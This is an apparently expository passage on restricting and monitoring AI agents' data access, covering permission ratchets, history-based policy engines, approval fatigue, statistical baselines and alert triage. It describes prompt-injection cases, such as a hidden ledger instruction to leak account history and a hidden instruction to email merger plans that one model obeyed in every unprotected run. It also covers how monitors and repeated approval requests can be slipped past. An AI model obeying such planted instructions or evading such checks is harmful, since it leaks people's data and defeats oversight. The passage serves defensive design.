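One option is to stop an agent that has read a lot from sending email outside the company or connecting to outside websites. The agent can keep reading, which suits a task that needs many records but has only one legitimate destination for its results. Another option is to narrow later queries, for example by requiring each one to name a customer on the affected tariff. The Chinese Wall rule was an early version of this, since opening one company's files removes access to its competitors' files.

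The system can also return summaries instead of records. An agent that receives only counts can still estimate how many customers a billing fault affected, but a series of summaries can reveal one person's data. The system can also pause the task until a person approves more access, or end it. Ending the task withdraws the agent's credentials but may leave work half done, such as a refund that the agent issued but did not record.

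### The Trust Ratchet

Cloudflare's design sets an agent's initial permissions with task templates. Its Trust Ratchet then removes permissions when particular events occur and never restores them during the task, mainly to stop the agent from leaking data. Silverlock gives the example of an agent that reconciles accounts every night. The agent fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two internal ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. It can also contact the processor's support service about certain exceptions.

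1. Before the task starts, the policy declares which events will trigger a restriction and what each restriction removes. Here, the event is the arrival of the settlement report.
2. The agent requests the report. The harness, which is the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, receives the report but keeps it from the language model.
3. The system moves the task from a state called "Baseline" to one called "Restricted", which removes access to the processor and its support service. Every enforcement point has to adopt the new state, clear its stored decisions and confirm that it has done so. The harness stops any work that began under the old permissions, and the network closes the affected connections.
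4. Once all the confirmations arrive, the harness releases the report to the agent. If one is missing or late, the harness withholds the report.
5. The agent reads the two ledgers and posts its summary under the restricted permissions. Nobody can restore the others during the task.

In the example, an attacker has hidden an instruction in one of the ledgers, telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the harness blocks it. The network also blocks a direct connection to the support service. A check that didn't account for earlier reads would have allowed the support case, because the task's original permissions included it.

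The finance channel stays open, but the agent can post only a status and numerical totals there, not free text. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak if an attacker controlled an approved destination or the permitted format were too broad.

The wait in step 3 matters because permissions can outlast the decision to withdraw them. Tallam cites a proof by Parakhin that when credentials expire after a fixed time, the number of unauthorised operations can grow with the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime. For instance, an agent that reads 20 records a second could open 1,200 more before a 60-second credential expired. A credential that is valid for a fixed number of operations limits the number of unauthorised operations however fast the agent works. The Trust Ratchet avoids this risk for the protected answer by withholding it until the old permissions have stopped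 working.

### Making a total trigger a restriction

The Trust Ratchet responds to declared events rather than to the total amount of data an agent reads, so its threshold is in effect one protected read. Once the settlement report arrives, the task is in the same state whether the agent reads ten ledger entries or ten million.

A company could declare a total as an event, but it would have to add a ledger of what the whole task tree has read and a data source that identifies the records in each answer. Cloudflare's activity log is not enough, because it operates outside the request path and records the scope of an answer only when the data source reports it. The harness would also have to update the ledger and change the task's permissions in a single transaction.

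The existing design helps, because the harness already holds the answer back. It could count the new items as FactGate does, and apply the restriction before release if the answer would take the total past the threshold. The total never falls during a task, which fits a mechanism that only removes permissions. The company could also set several thresholds. For billing disputes, it might count the customers whose account records the agent has opened:

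| Answer would bring the total to | What changes before release |
|---:|---|
| 2 customers | The agent can write only to the customer with the dispute, in a fixed format |
| 6 customers | Each new query must name a customer on the same tariff |
| 21 customers | The database returns only counts and averages unless a person approves up to 30 more records |
| 51 customers | The task ends |

Under these rules, the support agent that read 1,200 account records would have received at most 20 without approval and 50 with approval. The first restriction would hardly affect an ordinary dispute, because the agent has no reason to write to anyone else. A single query for all 10,000 records would cross every threshold at once, so the system should apply the strictest response and end the task before releasing anything.

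### Rules that use the history of a run

Several other systems base decisions on what has already happened in a run. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, which stores a run as a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with arrows showing which events each one depended on. Before an agent acts, PCAS follows the arrows back to find everything that led to the action, including the work of other agents, and applies the company's rules to that history.

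One rule blocks email to outsiders if the message depends on both a sensitive file and a file from an untrusted source. Palumbo and colleagues tested it with a hidden instruction to send secret merger plans to an outside address. A GPT-4.1-mini agent obeyed the instruction in all five runs when only its prompt prohibited this, and in none of the five runs with the rule in place. It also completed a legitimate task, emailing a report summary to a colleague, in every run. The rule is more selective than a restriction on the whole task because an agent that never received the sensitive data can still send email.

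Their larger test used customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight booked by accident. The airline does not allow the cancellation, and the customer then describes the reason as a "change of plans". Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted six tasks five times with PCAS and five times without it. The agents had the policy in their prompts when they ran without PCAS, but with PCAS they had only the feedback from blocked actions.

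Palumbo and colleagues report that policy compliance, measured as the share of runs that passed the benchmark's test, rose from 48% without PCAS (43 of 90) to 93% with it (84 of 90). The six remaining failures were mistakes such as choosing the wrong payment method, and none broke a policy. The researchers chose tasks that tend to provoke violations, so the 48% figure does not measure how often agents normally comply. None of the tasks limited how much data an agent could read.

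PCAS could enforce such a limit with some extra work. Its rules mostly test whether something happened. A rule against opening more than 20 customers' records could look for 21 reads and check that every pair involved different customers, but this would take 210 comparisons. The rule language also lets a developer write a counting function instead. In a later version of the paper, which calls the system FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues note that rate limits still require manual bookkeeping.

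A count would also have to include reads by other agents working in parallel. PCAS, as defined, evaluates only the events that an action depended on. If six sub-agents working in parallel each open 200 account records, the history for each one's next read contains only its own 200. All 1,200 would appear in one history only when an agent combined the results, after the sub-agents had already read the records.

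*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces a run's history to a fixed list of facts, each with a few possible values. One fact is whether the run already contains an allowed sensitive read. It becomes true at the first such read, and further reads don't change it. None of the published rules lists this fact among its main conditions. One rule does restrict later reads. Once an agent has made a payment, it cannot check the bank balance unless the user's task requires it. Other rules send the action to a person for approval.

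Each fact in ActGov must have few possible values because a solver checks the rules against every permitted combination before anyone uses the rules. A total could fit this design if a ledger supplied the number and the system sorted it into bands, such as 0, 1–20, 21–50 and more than 50 customers.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) attaches warning labels to information as it passes between agents. It holds back irreversible actions, such as sending data outside, until it has examined the path that led to them. An expanded version includes an AGGREGATION_RISK label for cases where combining individually permitted details creates a risk to a person. Where that label applies, the system blocks external sending or publication unless there is explicit evidence that the task requires it and that the recipient is authorised.

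The aggregation label addresses a problem that a count can miss, since three details about one person may be enough to identify them. But a language model helps assign the labels, and this label doesn't record how many details or people are involved. Adding it and two other labels lowered the share of successful attacks from 12.7% to 10.4%, while false alarms rose from 5.9% to 6.1%. The test does not show how much of that change came from the aggregation label.

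| System | After one sensitive read | After 1,200 | Needed to enforce a total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Ratchet | Restricted, if the policy lists that read | Same state | A ledger that triggers the restriction |
| PCAS | A rule can refer to the read | Same result, unless a rule counts | A count that covers the whole task tree |
| ActGov | "Prior sensitive read" is true | Still true | A fact with bands for the total |
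| SafeFlow | "Sensitive read" label | Same label, perhaps with "aggregation risk" | A label based on a ledger |

SafeFlow's aggregation rule also takes effect only when data is about to leave, so the agents may already have read far too much.

### Restrictions that stop useful work

Removing permissions can prevent agents from finishing legitimate tasks. Silverlock accepts that a broad Trust Ratchet policy denies harmless activity along with malicious activity. In the reconciliation example, the agent may discover an exception only when it compares the report with the ledgers, after it has lost access to the support service that handles exceptions. Someone would then have to authorise a second task.

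ActGov's results show how serious the drawbacks can be when rules do not fit the work. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested a DeepSeek agent on two sets of tasks, AgentDyn and AgentDojo, using rules developed either on similar tasks or on the other set.

| Rules | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.7% | 87.8% |
| Developed on similar tasks | 60.0% | 75.5% |
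| Developed on the other set | 10.0% | 22.4% |

No attacks succeeded under the unfamiliar rules, but the agent completed only one task in ten, which made it of little use. Even the well-matched rules lowered task completion by 12 to 17 percentage points. On AgentDyn, they reduced the attack success rate from 8.6% to 0.7%.

More precise restrictions can interfere much less with harmless work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and blocks actions that would break the user's instructions. For one agent, it cut harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed harmless runs fell only from 104 to 100. But the monitor needed good records of the run. When some records were missing and the monitor blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed 77% of harmless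 tasks, compared with 83% when the records were complete.

Most ordinary runs never reach a threshold on total access, so restrictions that begin there leave them unaffected. In the earlier example of 1,000 billing disputes, a limit of 100 items affected 30 legitimate runs. Closing an unneeded channel at the limit would disrupt those runs less than refusing all further reads. The company still has to check that each restriction allows the work that remains after the threshold, as the reconciliation example shows.

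### Approval requests that people grant without thought

Asking a person for approval can allow legitimate work that a fixed rule would block, but consent fatigue makes this check less effective. Silverlock compares the problem to Windows User Account Control, which prompted users so often that they ignored it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do.

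*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver work, not growing trust.

Writing rules in advance does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, depending on how the permissions worked. In an initial sample of 94 people, policies participants wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did.

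Better information helps users judge an agent's requests. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the permission prompt. In one scenario, the user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies full invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless to a user who can't see its history.

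| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the difference between that version and the full log could be due to chance. Harmful requests would be much rarer at work than in the study, so reviewers might become less attentive.

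An approval request based on total access can briefly show its combined effect, for example that the task has opened 20 customers' accounts, the dispute concerns one, and approval would allow 30 more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that let people edit a request as well as approve or reject it. A reviewer could then allow five more accounts instead of 30.

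Using a total also reduces the number of approval requests. In the billing example, staff would review 31 of 1,001 runs (the 30 legitimate ones over the limit and the hijacked one) instead of every read. Tallam cites a similarly selective delegation protocol, AITH, which sent 6.1% of cases to a person, blocked 14.4% and let the rest proceed. But 30 of the 31 billing requests would be harmless, so staff could still fall into the habit of approving them.

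The system should also limit how often an agent can request approval. If a reviewer had a 24.2% chance of approving each harmful request, and each decision were independent, five requests would give a hijacked agent a 75% chance of at least one approval. Real decisions are not independent, since a reviewer who has refused once may be more suspicious the next time, but repeated requests can still succeed. The company therefore needs a final limit, 50 customers in the billing example, that no approval can raise during the task.

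## Detecting unusual totals from past behaviour

An exposure budget needs a limit set in advance, but for some tasks nobody can choose one with confidence. A search for the cause of a billing fault, for example, might need 50 account records or 5,000. A company can still compare each run of such a task with a baseline, the range of access seen in past runs. A run far outside that range deserves a closer look, even if it broke no rule.

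### Building a baseline

A company can build a baseline from its access logs as follows:

1. It chooses what to count, such as the distinct account records read in each run.
2. It groups past runs that ought to resemble each other. The usual grounds are the agent, the kind of task, the data set and the hour of day.
3. It collects the totals for each group over a learning period, leaving out runs that it knows went wrong.
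4. It calculates the average total for each group and how much the totals vary.
5. It decides how far from the average a new total must be to raise an alert.

Grouping past totals by agent, kind of task, data set or hour of day removes differences that have innocent explanations. For example, a nightly backup may read more at 2 a.m. than anything does at noon. But using many narrow groups leaves little past data in many of them. With 10 agents, 20 kinds of task, 15 data sets and 24 hours, there are 72,000 possible groups.

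*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes software that normally compares the rows a person or service reads from a table with the rows they read from it at the same hour on other days. If it has fewer than five such hours to compare, it uses their other hours, then their reads of other tables, and finally other readers of the same table.

### Scoring a run

The usual score is a z-score, which gives the distance from the average in standard deviations. For totals, it works better on a logarithmic scale:

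z = (ln x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new run's total, ln is the natural logarithm, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the logarithms of past totals.

In the earlier example of 1,000 legitimate billing disputes, most runs read at most 20 items and one read more than 500. A bell curve with μ = 2.4 and σ = 1.2 fits the logarithms of those totals well. The support agent read 1,260 items, so its score is (7.14 − 2.4) / 1.2, or about 3.9. If the company sets the threshold at 3, a run raises an alert when it reads more than 403 items.

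The logarithm matters because a few legitimate disputes are very large. Without it, the average would be about 23 items and the standard deviation about 41, which would put the threshold at about 144 items. Roughly 16 in every 1,000 legitimate disputes would exceed that, compared with about 1 in 1,000 on the logarithmic scale.

A threshold of 403 is also far above the limit of 100 that had the lowest cost in the earlier comparison. A hijacked run that read 400 items would raise no alert, so a company that can justify a fixed limit should keep it and add the baseline to it.

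### Detecting slow growth

A z-score tests each total separately, so it can miss an agent that reads slightly more every day. A cumulative sum test, which factories have long used to monitor production, adds up small deviations:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the score for day t, S is the running sum, which starts at 0, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alert when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose a company scores the average total of each day's billing disputes, with k = 0.5 and h = 4:

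| Day | z-score | Running sum |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

The test raises an alert on day 6, although no single day's score comes near 3. If the daily average rises permanently by one standard deviation, this test takes about 8 days on average to raise an alert, while a daily threshold of 3 takes about 44. But the test also raises false alerts more often, with ordinary variation setting it off about once every 340 days, compared with once every 740 for the daily threshold. These figures assume that the scores follow a bell curve and that one day's score does not affect the next.

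The test needs a fixed reference period. If the software updates μ every day, slow growth in the totals also raises the average, and the scores stay small. The baselines in Canale's study continue to update after a 12-hour warm-up, which keeps them current but would also let them adapt to gradual growth.

### Volume baselines in a simulated company

Canale tested detection methods on a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The simulated company has 200 employees and 23 software services, and produces about 415,000 log entries a day. The simulation includes 26 kinds of attack as well as legitimate work that resembles them. Canale judged each method mainly by how many attacks it found before raising more than ten false alarms a day, since security staff can investigate only a limited number.

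Three of the attacks consist of little more than an unusual volume in a single log. In two of them, a service reads whole tables from a Spanner or Bigtable database. In the third, far more data than usual is copied between sites. At first, no method that stayed within the false-alarm limit found any of these attacks, because none had a baseline for those logs. Canale then added baselines for rows read and bytes copied, and tested them within the recommended combination of methods.

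| | Cases | Found, comparing the same hour | Found, ignoring the hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bulk database reads | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| Unusual copying between sites | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| **Total** | **39** | **29** | **24** |
| Change in false alarms a day | – | −1.2 | +0.8 |

With the hour included, the new baselines added no false alarms, and the total fell from 18.6 to 17.4 a day because some alerts that had been false now contained evidence of a real attack.

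Including the hour of day in the baseline made no difference to the number of bulk reads detected. It mattered for copying between sites, because nightly backups copy about 30 times as much data as daytime traffic. Without the hour, that variation hid most of the attacks, and the backups caused all the false alarms from the volume baselines. The hour is therefore worth including where legitimate volume follows a daily schedule, but it may add little elsewhere.

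In longer simulations with delayed logs and organisational changes, the baselines found 17 of 27 cases with the hour and 14 without it.

These results show that a simple baseline can find bulk reads that more elaborate methods miss, but the test favoured the method. Canale wrote the baselines after noticing the gap, so the test measures how well they fix a known problem. The complete system found 113 of 128 attacks of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. The simulated employees behave much more alike than real people do, which makes unusual behaviour easier to spot. The bulk readers were also conventional services rather than AI agents.

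### Baselines for the order of an agent's tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a baseline for AI agents from the order and meaning of their tool calls instead of the amount of data they read. The system uses the log of a gateway between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't need access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

The system works out from normal runs which tools come before which, and divides each run into short units. A language model then summarises similar units as rules. In a clinic, for example, one rule might link knee or arm pain to a referral to orthopaedics. The system first checks whether a new run's units have appeared before, then whether their contents satisfy the rules. Referring a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department would fail the second check even if the agent used the tools in a familiar order.

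The researchers built one agent that directs patients to clinic departments and another that submits purchase requests. For each, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs used an unfamiliar sequence of tools, and the other half used a familiar sequence with something wrong in its content.

| Agent and model used for detection | Abnormal runs found | Alerts that were right | Found by the model alone |
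|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 96.7% | 77.7% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 94.0% | 49.0% |

These are the best results for each agent. The published accuracy figures imply that the tests used equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs. If so, there were about 10 false alarms per 300 normal runs at the clinic (3.3%) and 18 per 300 in purchasing (6%). When runs were not divided into units, only 65% of the clinic alerts from DeepSeek-V3 were right.

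In a separate test at a technology company, staff attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, and the system found 132 of the 140 altered sequences.

Neither check counts how much an agent reads. If opening an account record after reading a ticket is normal, an agent could do this 1,200 times without breaking either kind of rule. But the gateway log contains each tool's output, so it could also supply the totals for a volume baseline.

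### What hospitals and insider-threat research have found

Much of the experience with this kind of monitoring comes from its use on people. Hospitals often let staff open almost any patient's record, because refusing access in an emergency could harm the patient. They then check the logs for misuse.

*Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, a case study by the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), describes a man who registered emergency patients at a Florida hospital group. From late 2009 to July 2011, someone using his login viewed summary information on more than 763,000 patients, 63 times the 12,100 that colleagues in the same job normally viewed. He was looking for car accident victims, whose details he sold to the manager of two chiropractic clinics.

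The range of records was also unusual, since many of the patients had gone to emergency rooms where he did not work. Counting screens would have understated how many patients' data he accessed, because he mostly used a screen that listed ten patients at a time and usually left it in under a second.

Comparing his access with his colleagues' would have revealed this early, but nobody did so. Even when the hospital dismissed him in July 2011 for opening a murdered doctor's record, it didn't check what else he had opened. It discovered the scheme only after a nurse complained that a caller knew the details of her daughter's accident. Staff also shared passwords, so investigators had to match the log with payroll records to show who had been at the computer. Agents that use their users' credentials create the same difficulty.

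#### Explaining accesses from other records

Another approach is to look for a reason for each access. Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) searched a hospital database for a link between the patient and the employee who opened the patient's record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why he opened her record, and an appointment with a colleague in his department may explain it too. At the University of Michigan's hospitals, such links explained more than 94% of about 4.5 million accesses.

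This narrows the search considerably but still leaves up to 270,000 accesses without an explanation. An explanation also does not prove that an access was proper. One of the researchers' rules treats an access as explained if the same employee has opened the record before, so after a single improper access, all the later ones could count as explained.

#### The shortage of known cases

Software can also learn from accesses that security staff have already judged. In *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access*, Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011) trained models on accesses that privacy officers had marked as suspicious or appropriate, using 26 features of each.

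*Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) built on that work with data from two Boston hospitals. The hospitals had recorded 34.1 million accesses in six months, but experts had judged only 1,504 of them. A security officer can examine at most a few hundred cases in each review period.

Officers also tended to choose conspicuous cases for those 1,504, often by picking a suspicious employee and then sampling that person's accesses, so the sample was not random. A model that does well on such cases may still miss less obvious excessive access.

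#### Insider-threat data

Canale also tried several methods on CERT r4.2, a synthetic data set used to study insider threats. It covers about 1,000 imaginary employees over 17 months, and the test included 70 cases of misconduct.

| Method | Cases found | False alarms a day | Alerts that were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baselines for each person | 89% | 291 | 0.5% |
| Several weak signals combined for each person | 46% | 1.5 | 11.6% |
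| Unusual order of events | 100% | 12,399 | 0.1% |

Combining signals removed nearly all the false alarms but missed about half of the cases that the baselines found.

Results were much worse on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baselines found 37% of the simulated attacks, with 32,000 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only 100 false alarms a day, they found none. The test shows that success on synthetic data may not carry over to real logs, but not how well a volume baseline would work, because these baselines mostly flagged logins to unfamiliar computers. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that tests on real hospital logs are rare.

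#### A US government control

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for US agencies and others, tells organisations to detect and protect against unauthorised data mining (control AC-23, "Data Mining Protection"). Its suggested methods include limiting the number and frequency of queries and notifying staff of atypical queries or accesses. It also links the control to insider-threat programmes, since an insider can use data mining to collect information before taking it out of the organisation.

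AC-23 sets no threshold, and each organisation chooses which methods to use and which data to protect. It is also optional in practice for many systems because, according to CSF Tools' *AC-23*, all of NIST's standard sets of controls omit it, even the set for systems where a breach would do the most harm.

### Why most alerts can be false

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alerts if excessive data access is rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, 10 of which access an excessive amount of data. A detector that flags 99% of excessive runs and 1% of legitimate ones would produce about 10 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones each day.

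- It flags 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 excessive runs.
- It flags 0.01 × 99,990 = 999.9 legitimate runs.
- The share of alerts that are right is 9.9 / (9.9 + 999.9), or 0.98%.

About 1 alert in 100 is therefore right. In general, if p is the share of runs that are excessive, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alerts is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). When p is very small, f matters far more than d:

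| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 10 | 41% |

The detector in the last row misses three excessive runs a day but produces 17 alerts instead of about 1,010. Most companies would do better with it, because nobody can investigate 1,010 alerts properly.

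At the clinic, 96.7% of the alerts from Liu and colleagues' system were right, but half of the test runs were abnormal. If only 10 in 100,000 runs were abnormal and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.3% of alerts would be right.

Accuracy can mislead even more, because software that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate in the example above. *Securing electronic health records against insider threats* reports an accuracy of 98.96% on data from a UK hospital.

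Requiring two signs of trouble before raising an alert can reduce false alarms. If two independent tests each had a 1% false-alarm rate, only 0.01% of legitimate runs would fail both, and about half of the alerts would be right. The improvement is usually smaller in practice because tests are seldom independent: one large legitimate job may look unusual in several ways.

The calculation also depends on what counts as excessive. If every run with a few unneeded reads counts, the share of excessive runs could be closer to 20% than to 0.01%. About 96% of the same detector's alerts would then be correct, but it would raise more than 20,000 a day. Investigating each one would be impractical, so the company would need to correct the agent's instructions or permissions.

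### After an alert

An alert should give the reviewer enough information to judge the run without searching through logs. It should include the total, the usual range, the declared task, the data stores involved, and the versions of the model and prompt. Alerts from the same task tree should be grouped into one case, because otherwise a single problem involving six sub-agents could lead to six separate investigations.

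In one of Canale's tests, automatic responses stopped attacks faster than human review but stopped fewer of them. The automatic responses stopped 17 attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, with 6 human reviews a day. Of the 16 automatic responses each day, two affected legitimate work. When a person reviewed every alert, the company stopped 32 attacks after a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day.

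An agent that reads 20 records a second could open more than 10,000 in 8.9 minutes, so it makes sense for software to pause the run at once and let a person decide what happens next. A mistaken pause does less damage than a mistaken cancellation. The system could instead leave the task running with fewer permissions.

Language models can help sort alerts, but they also dismiss real attacks. In Canale's tests, two Gemini models removed about 90% of the false alarms when they reviewed every alert. They also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had found.

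A fixed rule that sent the highest-risk alerts straight to people worked much better. In three simulations with this rule, Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 127 detected attacks. In three more simulations, it lost four attacks.

After the review, the company has to decide whether to count the run towards future baselines. It should count a legitimate run on an unusually large dispute but exclude a hijacked run, which would raise the threshold for detecting the next one.

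### Why agents strain baselines made for people

Most people work at a fairly steady pace, at similar hours, and change their habits slowly. Agents differ in all these respects, so methods developed for hospital staff and office workers are harder to apply to them.

An agent may read nothing for an hour and then several hundred records in a minute, so its hourly totals depend mostly on whether a task started in that hour. A total for each task is more informative because it does not depend on how fast the agent works.

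Work at 3 a.m. is a useful warning sign for an office employee but not for an agent that answers customers around the clock. The time of day can still help detect unusual activity in scheduled jobs. A support agent's daily data total may depend on when customers write in, but the total for each dispute probably does not.

An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly when the company installs a new model or rewrites the prompt. In the tests of unneeded tool calls described earlier, one model called twice as many tools as its predecessor, relative to the minimum needed. If a new model doubled the total for every billing dispute, the share of disputes above 403 items would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 130. Canale found that a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday raised false alarms only from 30 to 35 a day, but that test did not include a model change.

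A change to the model or prompt affects every copy of the agent at once. The Florida employee stood out because his colleagues behaved normally, but if a thousand copies of an agent start reading too much on the same morning, none will stand out from the others. The company has to compare them with the previous version, so it should record the model and prompt version with every run.

A company can rerun an agent's work, unlike a person's. Before installing a new model, it can give the model several hundred past tasks in a test copy of the database, compare the total data it accesses with the old totals, and investigate any large increase.

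### When excess is already normal

Habitual excess carries over into a baseline, just as it does into a limit based on past runs. Suppose an agent has always read exactly twice as much as necessary. Every total is then 2x instead of x, which adds ln 2 to every logarithm and to the average but leaves the standard deviation unchanged:

z = (ln 2x − (μ + ln 2)) / σ = (ln x − μ) / σ

An agent that habitually reads more data than it needs gets the same scores as one that reads only what it needs. No threshold can reveal this excess, because the method measures only differences from past behaviour. Using the median instead of the average helps when a minority of past runs were excessive, but not when most of them were.

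The company can reduce the problem by building its first baseline from runs that people have checked. But experts can check only a small number of cases, as Menon and colleagues found with hospital records, so this method works best for a few common kinds of task.

#### Comparing the total with the declared task

Comparing a total with the scope of the declared task helps show whether the total is justified, which a baseline of past behaviour can't show by itself. If a dispute should involve 15 items and the agent reads 30, this comparison reveals the excess on the first run, before a baseline exists. It also prevents false alarms about jobs such as the account migration, whose enormous total is all within scope.

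In the Florida investigation, the total of 763,000 patients showed that something was wrong. To prove the access was unauthorised, the investigator interviewed staff and established that someone in that job rarely needed the records of another emergency room's patients.

| | Usual total | Unusual total |
|---|---|---|
| **Within the expected scope** | No action | Check that the declaration is genuine and the scope is not too broad |
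| **Outside the expected scope** | Look for habitual excess or a scope that is too narrow | Pause the task and investigate |

If nobody can list the necessary records in advance, the company can adapt Fabbri and LeFevre's method. Software would check whether each record is linked to the task, for example because the customer is on the affected tariff or the invoice dates from the week of the fault. It would apply the baseline only to reads of records without such a link. A search that opened 300 affected accounts would raise no alert, while one that opened 40 unrelated accounts might. The links would need to come from the company's own records, because an agent could invent a reason for anything it had read.
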